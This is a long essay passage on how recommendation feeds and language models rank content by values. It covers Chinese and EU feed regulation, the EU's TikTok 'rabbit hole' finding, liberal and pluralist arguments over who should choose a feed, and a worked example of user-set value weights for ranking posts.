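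A further reason for doubt is that the American users of X had stated values that matched their likes but hardly matched their replies. Models show a related gap. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe earlier research in which models could accurately state how a group's opinions were spread, but didn't reproduce that spread when they gave individual answers. A model that can describe what a population thinks may therefore not reflect those views when it acts for individual members.

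Forced-choice answers are also unstable. Asseri and Asseri cite research showing that they can differ from what a model writes in its own words, and that they shift with small changes to the prompt. When Wightman and colleagues repeated their questions, the share of answers that differed from a model's usual one ranged from 5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 25% for DeepSeek V4.

A platform that checks only whether a model repeats its answers can miss which values it favours and how much its answers depend on the way it is asked. Asseri and Asseri asked the model JEV 24 questions about values in English and Arabic, sometimes describing an imaginary Saudi or American and sometimes describing no one. Its answers hardly varied when they repeated a request. When they described no one, its answers were closer to those it gave for Americans than to those it gave for Saudis in 15 of 16 versions of the test.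 In the remaining version, which asked in Arabic what an unnamed respondent would choose, its answers fell midway between the two. The difference between JEV's Saudi and American answers also shrank by more than a quarter when the questions were in Arabic.

### Testing the selection itself

A direct test would give the model the job it will do in practice. A company could collect 200 real items in several languages, including reports of air strikes, gossip, political arguments, religious lessons and family news. It could then ask the model to choose 20 for a user, and repeat the request many times, varying the order of the items and the wording of the instructions.

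The first result shows what the model promotes. If 20 of the 200 items are religious lessons, a random choice of 20 items would include two on average. A model that includes 0.5 on average shows religious lessons a quarter as often as chance would. This isn't necessarily a fault, because users may not want them. To find out, the company needs people from each country to mark which of the 200 items they would want to see. It should also ask people who live by different traditions which items ought to be left out, and why.

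Matched pairs would help show what drives the model's choices. The company could include the same talk on forgiveness twice, once from an imam and once from a priest, or the same account of an air strike from a ministry and from a villager. It would show the model only one version at a time. If the model picks the ministry's account much more often, it is favouring official sources, regardless of how it answers questions about trust in government.

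To test for flattening, the company could describe to the model two users from the same city, one who wants a daily religious lesson and no gossip, and another who wants celebrity news and no religion. If the model gives them nearly the same list, it is ignoring what they asked for. If the lists differ only when the company changes the users' nationality, the model is relying on a stereotype.

The company should run the test before and after every change to the model or the weights, and report the results for each group as well as the average. It should also decide in advance what counts as a failure, such as any group getting a tenth fewer of the items it wanted. Otherwise the staff will be tempted to accept whatever loss the new version causes.

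## What Chinese and European law require of feeds

Governments also decide what counts as a failure in a feed, and a company has to meet their standards as well as its own. ByteDance, for example, runs the video app Douyin in China and TikTok in Europe. Chinese law requires it to promote certain values on Douyin, while European law requires it to look for and reduce risks that TikTok creates.

### Mainstream values and positive energy

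Four Chinese government bodies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect on 1 March 2022. Article 6 requires companies to "uphold mainstream value orientations" and "vigorously disseminate positive energy" (*Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022). Article 11 applies this to the places everyone sees, such as front pages, trending searches and pop-up windows. The rules cover generated content as well as ranking and search, so they also affect AI assistants.

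The provisions define neither phrase, but official documents from 2026 make their meaning fairly clear. In July, the Cyberspace Administration (国家互联网信息办公室, 2026) published a draft revision of the general rules for internet services. The draft would require providers to uphold the leadership of the Communist Party and be guided by socialist core values. In November, a review of a year of policy in the regulator's magazine, *源清流清乾坤朗* (中国网信, 2026), praised an internet full of positive energy and quoted Xi Jinping's call for more online publicity for the Party's theories.

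"Mainstream" values are therefore the ones the Party promotes, and a company couldn't discover them by surveying Chinese users. They aren't simply Confucian values either. The Confucian philosopher Mencius rebuked kings, but a company that has to spread "positive energy" has a reason to rank a true and courteous complaint about an official below a film of volunteers planting trees.

The provisions also give users protections similar to those in European law. Article 8 forbids models that lead people into addiction or excessive consumption, and Article 16 requires companies to explain the basic principles and purposes of their recommendations. Under Article 17, companies must let users either refuse recommendations based on their personal characteristics or switch recommendations off. Users must also be able to delete the tags the software has attached to them. A company that breaks Article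 17 and refuses to correct the fault faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, and regulators can suspend its updates. The provisions set no fine for breaking Article 6 and refer to other laws instead.

Switching recommendations off may do little to reduce the government's influence on what users see. They can still see the front page and the trending list, where Article 11 requires mainstream values. Article 14 forbids companies from manipulating those lists to influence public opinion, so the rules limit companies' power over opinion much more than the state's.

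### Breaking the cocoon

Chinese regulators also object to repetitive feeds. They call the problem an "information cocoon", in which people choose only information that pleases them and lose the chance to encounter other views. *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*, a Chinese commentary available in translation from CSIS, traces the term to Cass Sunstein's 2006 book *Infotopia*.

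On 24 November 2024, China's Cyberspace Administration ordered companies to fix algorithms that create information cocoons. *Beijing's internet censors have a new target* (Lim, 2024) reported that companies had until the end of the year to inspect themselves, and that officials would evaluate the results in January and could demand further improvements by 14 February. The order also covered addictive features, discriminatory pricing and unrealistic deadlines for delivery workers.

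By May 2025 Douyin had added a tool that shows users what they have recently watched and lets them adjust their preferences. Xiaohongshu, a social shopping app, had a similar tool and an "Explore More" button for leaving the cocoon with one click. But an official at the regulator said some of the new features were ineffective and feeds still fell short of public expectations (Dou, 2025, *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms as China Cracks Down*).

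Two researchers at a Chinese institute for popular science were still dissatisfied in September 2026. In their opinion article *“破茧”功能，何以真正破除“信息茧房”*, 王 and 张 (2026) complain that platforms bury these tools deep in their settings and that very few people use them. They add that the software soon narrows the feed again unless users respond eagerly to unfamiliar material straight away. The article gives no usage figures, but the complaint is plausible, because the ranking still rewards the behaviour that built the cocoon. The IT professional who wrote the CSIS commentary in 2022 described a similar problem, having struggled to find the off switch in several major apps. He suggested that companies should need a user's express permission before personalising anything.

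王 and 张 propose two remedies that would have quite different effects. Platforms would give extra weight to science content from national research institutes, good universities and well-known scholars. A tool would also follow an article on a contested scientific topic with one from another angle. Under the first remedy, a man who watches only cookery videos might see astronomy from a state observatory, so his feed would cover more subjects but include no views that his government disliked.

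The government also proposed stricter rules for minors in September 2026. The draft would limit algorithms that entice minors and ban virtual companion services for them, according to Caixin's *未成年人用网拟定新规* (2026).

### Risks, rights and a feed without profiling

The European Union's Digital Services Act doesn't list values for feeds to promote. Article 27 requires all but the smallest platforms to state the main criteria behind their recommendations, why those criteria matter and how users can change them. Under Article 38, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. Profiling means automatically analysing personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. The version without profiling doesn't have to be the default, so many people will probably never see it.

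Article 34 requires these large platforms to assess the serious risks their services create, including risks to fundamental rights, public debate, elections, minors and mental well-being. Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks by reasonable, proportionate and effective means.

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken both articles. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with one type of video, the more of it the feed recommends. The Commission calls this a "rabbit hole" and considers it harmful when the videos are about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image. It alleges that TikTok neither assessed this risk properly nor did enough to reduce it.

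The Commission found that TikTok's attempts to vary the feed don't work, Martin (2026) reported in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*. Officials said that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that pressing "not interested" stops working after a while. Their complaint closely resembles the Chinese one about day trips. They also believed theirs was the first enforcement action of its kind anywhere, although China had ordered its companies to fix repetitive feeds two years earlier.

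The legal scrutiny depends partly on what TikTok measured. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines the company's 2025 risk report. TikTok rated the risk from a broad group of problems, including repetitive content and extended use, as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. Part of its evidence was the number of videos it had removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But the safeguard against repetition applies to videos that break no rule, so counting removals can't show whether users still get several sad videos in a row. TikTok may have had better evidence. Martin cites a Bloomberg report that the company withheld such safeguards from about 10% of its users as a control group, which would have let it compare what the two groups saw.

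The Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to what users explicitly say they want, stop using viewing time as a signal and make its controls easier to reach. An example with invented numbers shows what this could do. Suppose the feed uses this formula:

score = 0.01 × seconds watched + 0.5 × chance of a like − 2 × chance of "not interested"

The software predicts that a girl will watch a weight-loss video for 30 seconds, with a 5% chance of a like and a 10% chance that she presses "not interested". The video scores 0.30 + 0.025 − 0.20 = 0.125. It predicts 8 seconds for a cookery video, with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of "not interested", so that video scores 0.08 + 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.11. The weight-loss video ranks first only because she will probably watch it for longer. Without viewing time, it would score −0.175 and the cookery video would score 0.03.

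Likes are ambiguous signals too. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) points out that people may like a video because they think its subject deserves attention, or save it to criticise it later. Removing viewing time as a signal would therefore solve only part of the problem.

TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users direct control over what they see, according to Chan (2026), in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*. The company can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission makes a final decision. A fine could reach 6% of annual revenue and could come in 2027, according to AsiaOne's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026). The German group puts the maximum at around €10 billion if the Commission bases it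 on ByteDance's worldwide revenue. The group also complains that the case has been open since February 2024 and that the Commission could already have ordered interim measures.

European lawmakers are also considering more specific rules. The KIDS Act, proposed in September 2026, would forbid platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children.

### How neutral the European approach is

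A Douyin engineer could comply with Article 6 by adding a bonus to the formula for posts labelled "positive energy", which would favour particular messages. The Commission is asking TikTok to remove a term from the formula. That change would affect football clips and sermons as much as dieting videos.

The Commission can therefore reasonably claim to be neutral about content. Its officials stressed that they weren't asking TikTok to remove anything, and the investigators chose to study videos that were lawful and within TikTok's own rules. Many would be harmless on their own, such as "what I eat in a day" videos.

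But the investigators still had to decide which kinds of repetition were harmful. A feed of 500 football clips is as repetitive as one of 500 videos about loneliness, but the Commission has not objected to feeds of football clips. Its staff analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. Mental health is a sensible standard, especially for children, but there are others. A Muslim who regards time as a trust from God might object just as strongly to 500 harmless jokes. A recently widowed man might want a month of videos about grief, and a system that spread them out to protect his mood could separate him from the people who understand him best. Software that detects weight-loss content might also flag videos about fasting in Ramadan or Lent.

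The remedies also have a moral basis, because putting explicit preferences ahead of viewing time follows the liberal account, on which a good information diet is one the person would endorse. That helps the girl in the example, who is more likely to press "not interested" on the weight-loss video than to like it. It doesn't help a person with an eating disorder who both asks for dieting videos and watches them. *EU charges TikTok over leading users into harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes the Commission's warning that repeated exposure may worsen existing eating disorders. If TikTok has to protect her anyway, it must treat dieting videos differently because of their subject. Otherwise, it can keep recommending them to one of the users most at risk.

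European law is thus more neutral between political opinions than between ideas of a good life. Even its political neutrality depends on the Commission's restraint, since a future Commission could describe a party it disliked as a risk to public debate. A platform could challenge that decision in the EU's courts, and no article of the Act requires it to put the Commission's own values on its front page.

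### When location stands in for values

The Chinese provisions cover services within mainland China, and the European Act covers services offered to people located or established in the EU, wherever the company is based. A company therefore needs to know where a user is to know which rules apply, but it is mistaken if it also treats her location as evidence of what she values.

Suppose a company builds a "Chinese" setting around mainstream values and gives it to a Uyghur Muslim in Urumqi who wants religious lessons. Article 10 forbids companies to record "unlawful or harmful information" as a user's interest. If officials class the lessons as harmful, the company cannot legally record her interest in them, however often she looks for them. It would be giving her the government's information diet while describing it as suited to her culture. An earlier draft also barred "discriminatory or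 biased user tags", but the final version left that protection out.

A dissident in Shanghai wants to read about a detained lawyer, but Article 13 lets platforms distribute news only from state-approved outlets. If none of them covers the case, she can't click on a report about it. A company that studied clicks in China might then conclude that people there don't care about detained lawyers, even though its data reflect what the rules let them see.

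A student who moves from Chengdu to Lyon gains a right to a feed without profiling when she arrives, but moving doesn't give her French opinions. A default "French" feed would be a guess about her views. Keeping her on the Chinese setting because her phone is in Chinese would be worse, since it would apply the Chinese government's priorities to someone its provisions no longer cover.

Europeans can also end up with the majority's diet, though in a milder way. TikTok announced in 2023 that European users who turned off personalisation would see videos popular where they live and around the world. A Muslim teenager in a small Danish town who does this to escape weight-loss videos may instead get whatever her neighbours watch. A feed built from subjects and accounts she picked herself would avoid both. Article 38 probably allows such a feed, because the software wouldn't have to infer her interests.

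A company can obey the law and still limit the damage from a state-set diet, whether or not the state has the moral authority to set one. It should use location to decide which legal rules apply and users' choices to decide the rest. It should also record every item that a local rule has added, removed or moved, and show users that record where the law permits. Its engineers need the record even where users can't see it. Without it, they could train a worldwide model on Chinese clicks and mistake the effects of Article 13 for the tastes of Chinese users.

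## Who may choose: users, communities, states or companies

Governments can force a company to change its feed, but that power alone doesn't give them the right to decide what people read. In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that anyone who governs others must explain what they use their power for, how they use it, and who gave them the right to it. He thinks the people who run platforms govern others, because they make and enforce the rules of social life online.

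A company can make reasonable decisions through careful procedures and still lack the proper authority to make them. In Lazar's example, Facebook's Oversight Board often decides reasonably and carefully, but its authority comes only from Facebook's decision to create it.

### Why no ranking is neutral

In a feed ordered by time, nobody has to decide which posts to rank highest. Mastodon, a social network of separately run servers, orders most of its feeds this way, and its users often describe this as "not using an algorithm", according to *Understanding Decentralized Social Feed Curation on Mastodon* (2025). One participant liked seeing exactly what had been posted while she was away, but another missed having software that put the most relevant posts at the top.

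Ordering posts by time is also a ranking rule. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models a chronological feed by making each followed account's visibility proportional to how much it posts. If a woman follows a news agency that posts 40 times a day, a mosque that posts four times, and six friends who post once each, about eight of every ten posts she sees will come from the agency and about one from all her friends combined.

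A lottery doesn't avoid the problem, because somebody has to decide whether to treat posts or accounts equally. If every post gets a ticket, the shares stay the same. If every account gets a ticket, the agency's share falls from 80% to 12.5%, and her friends supply three-quarters of what she sees.

Other simple ranking rules also favour some posts over others. *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* (2026) predicts that newest-first ranking lets new posts displace older ones whatever their quality, and that ranking by reshares makes popular posts more popular. Feeds that users choose for themselves can also favour authors who have appeared in them before. *Whose Posts Get Ranked* (2026) compared identical posts by different authors in Bluesky's custom feeds, which outsiders build and users select. Among copies posted within half an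 hour of each other, those by authors new to a feed were 27 percentage points less likely to appear in it.

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that taking no position favours whichever side is already stronger, and that a moderate view is also a position. It still holds that a system can be more or less neutral. One of its eight ways of getting closer to neutrality is to have many systems with different leanings, so that no single one has to be neutral.

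In a second lecture, *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention* (2024), Lazar grants that a chronological feed has a moral advantage, because nobody at the company sets themselves above the users by judging one person's posts to be better than another's. But he thinks relying on a chronological feed "fetishizes" neutrality, because it leaves users to do the filtering and gives up the chance to help people with a common cause find each other. A company can reasonably offer a chronological feed to people who want one, but it can't claim to have avoided a choice by making it the default.

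### Users and their "real" wishes

The case for letting users choose starts from the fact that their time and minds are their own. *Two Concepts of Liberty* (Berlin, 1958) describes negative liberty as the area in which a person can act without interference from others. John Stuart Mill held that people should be free to make mistakes within that area, because being forced into what others think is good for them is worse than making them. Overriding a reader's wishes about her feed therefore wrongs her, even if it improves her.

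Berlin also offers a warning for anyone who builds a feed around considered preferences. Other people sometimes know better than a woman does what is good for her, but they make a different claim when they say she has already chosen it because her "real" self would want it. Berlin calls this claim a "monstrous impersonation" because it lets people coerce her while insisting that she is free. A company that hides gossip because she switched on a gossip filter is following her wishes. If it hides gossip because a model predicts that a wiser version of her would want that, it should call this protection and let her refuse it.

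However, users have weak self-control, and Lazar points out that platforms help form the preferences users express. Users' choices also affect other people, such as the singer in the gossip story, who may never have opened the app. Berlin quotes the saying "Freedom for the pike is death for the minnows" to argue that the liberty of some people depends on restraining others.

The objections to letting users choose their own feeds limit users' claim to decide, but they don't give the company that right. Weak self-control is a reason to help people keep to limits they have set for themselves. If a platform has shaped someone's tastes, that person has reason to try other feeds, and the company that shaped those tastes is a poor choice to decide for them. Harm to others justifies limits on what a feed promotes. Children are an exception, because someone else has to make some of their choices while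 they are young.

The choice is harder when someone whose behaviour suggests an eating disorder asks for dieting videos. The disorder may be driving the request, but the software may also be wrong about her. If she is an adult, the company could stop recommending the videos, explain why, leave them available through search and let her reverse the decision. This is still paternalism, and it protects her less than a ban would, but the company doesn't pretend that she asked for it. If she is 13, the company could impose the restriction without letting her reverse it.

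### Communities and their dissenters

Some goods exist only when people pursue them together. Fasting is different when the whole street does it, and one visitor who puts away his phone can't restore conversation to a *majlis*. Settings that each user chooses alone don't provide these goods, so communities have a claim to shape what their members share. *Recommending With, Not For* (2025) argues that the people a recommender affects should have power over its design and evaluation, not just controls they can adjust afterwards. It also hypothesizes that people will trust a system more if their communities had a say in it.

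In a 1962 television interview, which appears in the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library's *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin explained why being ruled by one's own group appeals to people. Someone governed by her own nation, tribe or Church may feel free, and then mind very little how much of her life it controls. He saw no way to reconcile this idea of freedom with the liberal one.

A dissenting member may strongly object to the community choosing her feed, because whoever speaks for the community can use it to keep her from learning that others share her doubts. Software could make this worse. *VASTU* (2026) tested whether language models can recognise what online communities value and found that the models struggle to do so. It also warns that curation aligned with a community's values may entrench the community's biases.

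Under the best arrangement for her, communities publish settings, members choose whether to adopt them, and nobody is told who has stopped using them. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because her family can still demand to see her phone.

### States, voters and propaganda

Citizens can vote a democratic government out, which they can't do to a company or a council of elders. Lazar holds that the authority to govern comes from the community being governed, through democratic procedures. A state can also hold competitors to the same rule. If one company removes a feature that keeps teenagers awake, it may lose them to a rival, but if the law bans the feature for all companies, neither gains an advantage.

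A government that controls feeds also controls much of what citizens know when they judge it, as China's rules on "mainstream" values show. Elections don't remove this danger for minorities. Berlin distinguishes who governs people from how far the government interferes with them, and notes that a democracy may take away liberties that a tolerant despot would allow. A majority could vote to keep a small sect's sermons out of every feed. Lazar acknowledges that it is hard to say which democracy should govern a platform that operates across borders.

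This danger is much smaller if the state may restrict harmful features and require disclosure, subject to review by independent courts, but may not select the views that feeds promote. The boundary isn't always clear. The Forum on Information and Democracy's *Pluralism of News and Information in Curation and Indexing Algorithms* (2023) recommends that platforms prioritize credible official sources in a few areas, including elections and suicide prevention. Few people would object to a notice of polling hours, but a government that feared defeat might also classify its own campaign as election information.

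### Companies and the default

Someone has to decide what the feed will show before the first user arrives, and only the company can do that. It also knows the software and can fix a fault within hours. Fisher and colleagues add that private companies have free speech rights. A small app that openly offers Catholic news wrongs nobody by favouring it, but this defence is much weaker for a network that people need to reach their relatives.

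The company is unelected and has mixed motives. *Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) lists fifteen objectives that can keep a platform from giving independent advice, including selling advertisements, keeping users and spreading an ideology. Users often can't tell whether an item is prominent because it is relevant or because someone paid. A company may also say it promotes "wellbeing" when it is promoting longer visits.

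The company has to set a default, but that doesn't entitle it to set whichever it likes. The Forum on Information and Democracy recommends that the default be either a feed without personalisation or a recommender picked at random from a store of competing ones. The first option tends to give everyone the majority's information diet. The second spreads power among more curators, but someone must decide which curators the store admits, and a user could be assigned to one she despises. A company could instead ask new users to choose from a list with nothing selected in advance, but it would still need a default for those who will skip the question.

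### Agreement without shared reasons

None of the four has a good claim to decide everything, so it matters what they could agree on. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) asked how a democracy can remain stable when its citizens will never agree on the purpose of life. He answered that they need to agree only on principles for their main institutions, and may do so for different moral reasons. One citizen supports toleration because her religion requires it, another because he follows Kant or Mill, and a third because she thinks political values such as basic liberties normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them.

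Rawls distinguishes an overlapping consensus, in which groups support the same principles for their own moral reasons, from a truce. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century both believed that rulers should suppress heresy, so either side would have stopped tolerating the other once it was strong enough. A curator can test any proposed rule by asking whether each group would still support it if that group ran the platform. For example, a rule against recommending posts that humiliate private people passes only if its supporters would also protect people they dislike.

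Rawls was writing about constitutional democracies, whose citizens already share some political ideas that the users of a worldwide app may not. Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, nevertheless applies Rawls's approach to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020). He argues that the task is to find principles that people with different beliefs can regard as fair, rather than to discover the true morality and program it into machines. He doesn't think each country's own principles are enough, partly because some widely supported practices are oppressive and partly because a global technology can't easily be divided along borders.

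His leading candidate for a shared minimum is human rights. African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thinkers have defended them, on grounds ranging from the sanctity of life to the promotion of welfare. Many states have also formally accepted them. For example, every member of the United Nations except the United States has ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child.

People still disagree about what human rights require. A singer's right to privacy, for example, can conflict with a gossip writer's right to freedom of expression. Gabriel says that rights against harm have wide support but give little guidance, while rights to goods and services give more guidance but have less support. Human rights also mainly concern how states treat individuals, so someone has to work out how they apply to a feed.

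Gabriel warns that it may be too early to speak of a consensus on AI. A review of 84 sets of AI principles found that they converged on five, including transparency and fairness, but differed on what these meant. Companies had written the largest share, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented. A company should therefore keep its universal rules few and specific, and expect to revise them.

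Gabriel also considers Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose rules without knowing their own beliefs or position. He thinks they would want safety and human control, and might give priority to whoever was worst off. A curator could likewise judge a default by how it treats the user it serves worst. For example, someone who might be a convert in a hostile family would not accept a feed that showed her religion to everyone who shared her tablet.

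### Why the weights have no correct setting

Berlin's value pluralism explains why a shared minimum can't be extended into a complete ranking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin*, he held that there is no "common currency" for measuring one real good against another. A ranking formula acts as such a currency by turning calm, knowledge and friendship into points and adding them up. A company may need a formula like this to order posts, but if Berlin is right, it can't claim to have found the correct weights.

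On a moderate reading of Berlin, people can still judge reasonably between goods in particular cases, so some weights are worse than others. Berlin also thought that the first public obligation is "to avoid extremes of suffering". This supports having a curator put a few firm protections ahead of any weights and describe honestly what each setting sacrifices.

### Three layers

These arguments suggest dividing the decision:

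1. **A universal floor.** This would include the three narrow prohibitions on which the traditions largely agree, which concern harmful unverified accusations, features that keep people past their own limits, and the humiliation of private people. Human rights add protection for children and a rule against exposing a user's religion, politics or sexuality to others.
2. **Community and national options.** Mosques, newspapers, unions, schools and public broadcasters could publish settings under their own names. Local law would apply as well.
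3. **Individual choice.** Users could adopt an option, combine it with another, change it or leave it.

No option could switch off the floor. The company would still set a default for people who chose nothing, and should publish its reasons.

### Liberalism under another name

A critic can accept every detail of this arrangement and still reject its structure, because users can leave the Islamic, Confucian or national option but nobody can opt out of the rule that lets individuals leave. A Muslim who believes that God forbids backbiting finds this duty offered as one option alongside celebrity news. That presents obedience to God as a preference, which changes the duty even for people who keep it. A community that loses its young people may also lose a language or a shared fast that those who remain can't sustain.

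Some of the critic's evidence comes from liberals themselves. Berlin acknowledged that the ideal of individual liberty is hardly older than the Renaissance and has seldom inspired large numbers of people. Rawls conceded that any workable idea of justice for a democracy must in some sense be liberal. According to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), he also thought that institutions cannot be neutral in their effects, even if they don't aim to favour any way of life. The philosopher John Gray uses pluralism itself to argue against liberalism. If liberty is only one real good among several, he argues, a community may reasonably rank obedience or solidarity above it.

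One reply comes from Rawls himself, who kept Kant's ideal of autonomy and Mill's ideal of individuality out of his political principles because they are ideals for the whole of life. Similarly, the right to leave a setting implies only that a software company should not hold anyone to a religion, not that a self-chosen life is better than an obedient one. A mosque may still teach that the filter is a duty. Believers can also have reasons from their own traditions to support this right. Many Muslims cite the Qur'an's statement that there is no compulsion in religion (2:256), and Confucius told Yan Hui that becoming humane depends on oneself. Muslim scholars disagree about how far the Qur'anic verse applies, so this won't persuade everyone.

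The layers could also give commitments more weight than passing preferences. A user could ask for a week's delay before any change to her settings takes effect, or a group of adults could agree to keep a shared setting throughout Ramadan. This would let people bind themselves, alone or together, as they do with vows. A lifetime lock would go too far, because it would let an 18-year-old decide for the person she becomes at 40.

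Removing the option to leave wouldn't make the arrangement neutral. It would shift the burden from communities that lose members to members who want to go. That seems worse, because a community without control of the feed can still influence its members through sermons, schools and family meals, while a member who can't leave may not be able to find out what the alternatives are.

The critic is still right that the layered answer isn't neutral. It takes a liberal view of people's freedom to leave, and a company that adopts it should say so. George Crowder, who once derived liberalism from pluralism alone, now thinks the argument works only under modern conditions. Those conditions exist in a large city where people of many traditions share the same schools and apps.

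### A fifteen-year-old in Neukölln

Elif, an invented example, is 15 and lives in Neukölln, a district of Berlin. Her parents' families came from Turkey. She is a devout Muslim, but she and her parents want different feeds, and her school and the state have their own concerns.

| Item | Parents | School | State | Elif |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip of a classmate crying | Leave out | Leave out | Leave out | Would probably watch |
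| Advice on fasting in Ramadan | Show | Show, with health advice | Prevent a stream of weight-loss videos | Wants it |
| Talks in German by a female Muslim scholar | Leave out, because they trust their own preacher | No view | No view | Wants them |
| Essay against religion by a former Muslim | Leave out | Assigns it for an ethics lesson | No view | Will read it, but doesn't want more |
| Evening stopping time | 9 pm | Early enough for school | Some protection for minors | 10:30 pm |

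The floor settles the first item, so the app doesn't recommend the clip, even though Elif would watch it. The floor also prevents the company from revealing her religion to others. The company doesn't need to guess her religion from her name or her Turkish-language phone, because she can pick an Islamic option herself.

European law requires a platform to reduce risks to its users' mental health, so it should break up a run of weight-loss videos shown to a woman fasting for Ramadan. It can keep showing her advice on fasting from doctors and her mosque, because a religious fast isn't a diet. The platform will need reviewers who understand Ramadan to tell the two apart.

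The mosque and the school can each publish an option, and Elif can combine them. Her parents would like the mosque's option to be compulsory. The Convention on the Rights of the Child requires governments to respect parents' guidance, but in keeping with the child's growing capacities. German law lets children decide their own religious affiliation from age 14. Her parents therefore have a stronger claim over how long she scrolls than over whom she listens to. If they insist, the app should stop at nine, since a bedtime doesn't restrict what she can believe, but it should keep the scholar's talks.

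She can open the essay through the school's link. The app shouldn't treat this as a new interest or send her parents a list of what she has read. Her parents may, however, choose her eight-year-old brother's option for him, as long as it meets the floor.

Elif's father may complain that the company has taken his daughter's side, and on matters of belief it has. He can still argue with her, take her to his mosque or take away her phone. But the same rule would protect her faith if her parents were secular and wanted every religious talk removed.

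## Letting users set the values that rank their feed

Elif can choose her mosque's option, but software still has to use that choice to rank posts. A topic setting is too crude for this. If she asks for posts about religion, she may get a talk on forgiveness, a quarrel between two preachers and an insult to Muslims. She could be more exact by choosing the values that posts should express.

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a user-controlled ranking and tested it on Americans' own X feeds. A language model labels each post for the values it expresses, the user sets how much each value counts, and a formula reorders the posts.

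### Nineteen values and one formula

The method needs a list of values to begin with. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues chose Schwartz's basic human values, which the audit of X's ranking also used. For Schwartz, a value is a broad standard of what is good that guides a person in many situations, so someone who prizes honesty does so with strangers as well as friends. His 19 values fall into four groups:

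| Group | Values, in plain words |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | Independent thought, independent action, novelty, pleasure |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power, wealth, reputation |
| Conservation | Personal security, security of society, tradition, obeying rules, not upsetting others, humility |
| Self-transcendence | Caring, dependability, concern for all people, protecting nature, tolerance |

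Schwartz's circle has four groups of values, with self-enhancement opposite self-transcendence and openness to change opposite conservation. In this theory, achievement conflicts with caring because pursuing your own success can get in the way of looking after others. Pleasure, reputation and humility each lie on the border between two groups.

The model GPT-4o reads each post, including its pictures and links, and gives it a score from 0 to 6 for every value. A score of 6 means that the post strongly supports the value. A score of 0 means that the value is absent or that the post contradicts it. The user then has a slider for each value, which runs from −1 (show less) to 1 (show more) in steps of 0.25 and starts at 0. The software combines the two sets of numbers:

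score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₉v₁₉

Each v is the label for one value, and each w is the user's ranking weight for that value. X's own formula has the same form but uses predicted responses instead of labelled values. Posts with equal scores stay in the order X gave them.

To check the labels, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared GPT-4o with human raters on about 4,500 posts, each rated by at least four people. On average, the model's score differed from the mean human score by 0.95 points, while a single rater's score differed from the mean of the others by 1.07, so the model was slightly better than a single rater at predicting how people typically read a post. Its error was smaller than a single rater's for caring (1.31 against 1.62) but larger for personal security (0.63 against 0.46).

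The overall average may overstate the model's accuracy, because most posts don't express any given value, and a score of 0 is nearly right for those posts. The model can also match the typical rater without matching the user. A devout Muslim and an atheist may disagree about whether a post on headscarves expresses tolerance, and the model may lean towards Western interpretations, as other models lean towards Western answers on surveys.

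### Two users and the same five items

Suppose the software has to order the war footage, the gossip about the singer, the opposing argument, the religious lesson and the news about a friend's father. It uses only three values, and the labels are invented:

| Item | Caring | Tradition | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| War footage | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Gossip | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Opposing argument | 1 | 0 | 3 |
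| Religious lesson | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Family news | 6 | 1 | 0 |

The high caring score for war footage is realistic. The instructions for GPT-4o include a sample post about the death of a child carrying a white flag, and the post is labeled 6 for caring.

Ruth, a retired churchwarden, sets caring to 0.5, tradition to 1 and novelty to −0.5. Marco, a student, sets caring to 0.5, tradition to −0.5 and novelty to 1. The religious lesson gets these scores:

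Ruth: 0.5 × 4 + 1 × 6 − 0.5 × 0 = 8

Marco: 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 6 + 1 × 0 = −1

The same calculation for every item gives two different feeds, with scores in brackets:

| Place | Ruth | Marco |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Religious lesson (8) | Gossip (5) |
| 2 | Family news (4) | War footage (4.5) |
| 3 | War footage (1.5) | Opposing argument (3.5) |
| 4 | Opposing argument (−1) | Family news (2.5) |
| 5 | Gossip (−2.5) | Religious lesson (−1) |

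The opposing argument comes fourth for Ruth, although she never asked to see fewer views she rejects. It ranks low because it expresses little caring and no tradition, and its novelty lowers its score further. Marco's top two items are only half a point apart, so an ordinary labelling error could swap them.

If Marco finds his feed too cold and moves caring up one step to 0.75, the war footage, which shows dead civilians, rises to first place with 5.75. The news about his friend's father reaches only third, with 4. The software did the sum correctly, but the top result isn't the kindness Marco wanted.

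### Whether people can recognise their own settings

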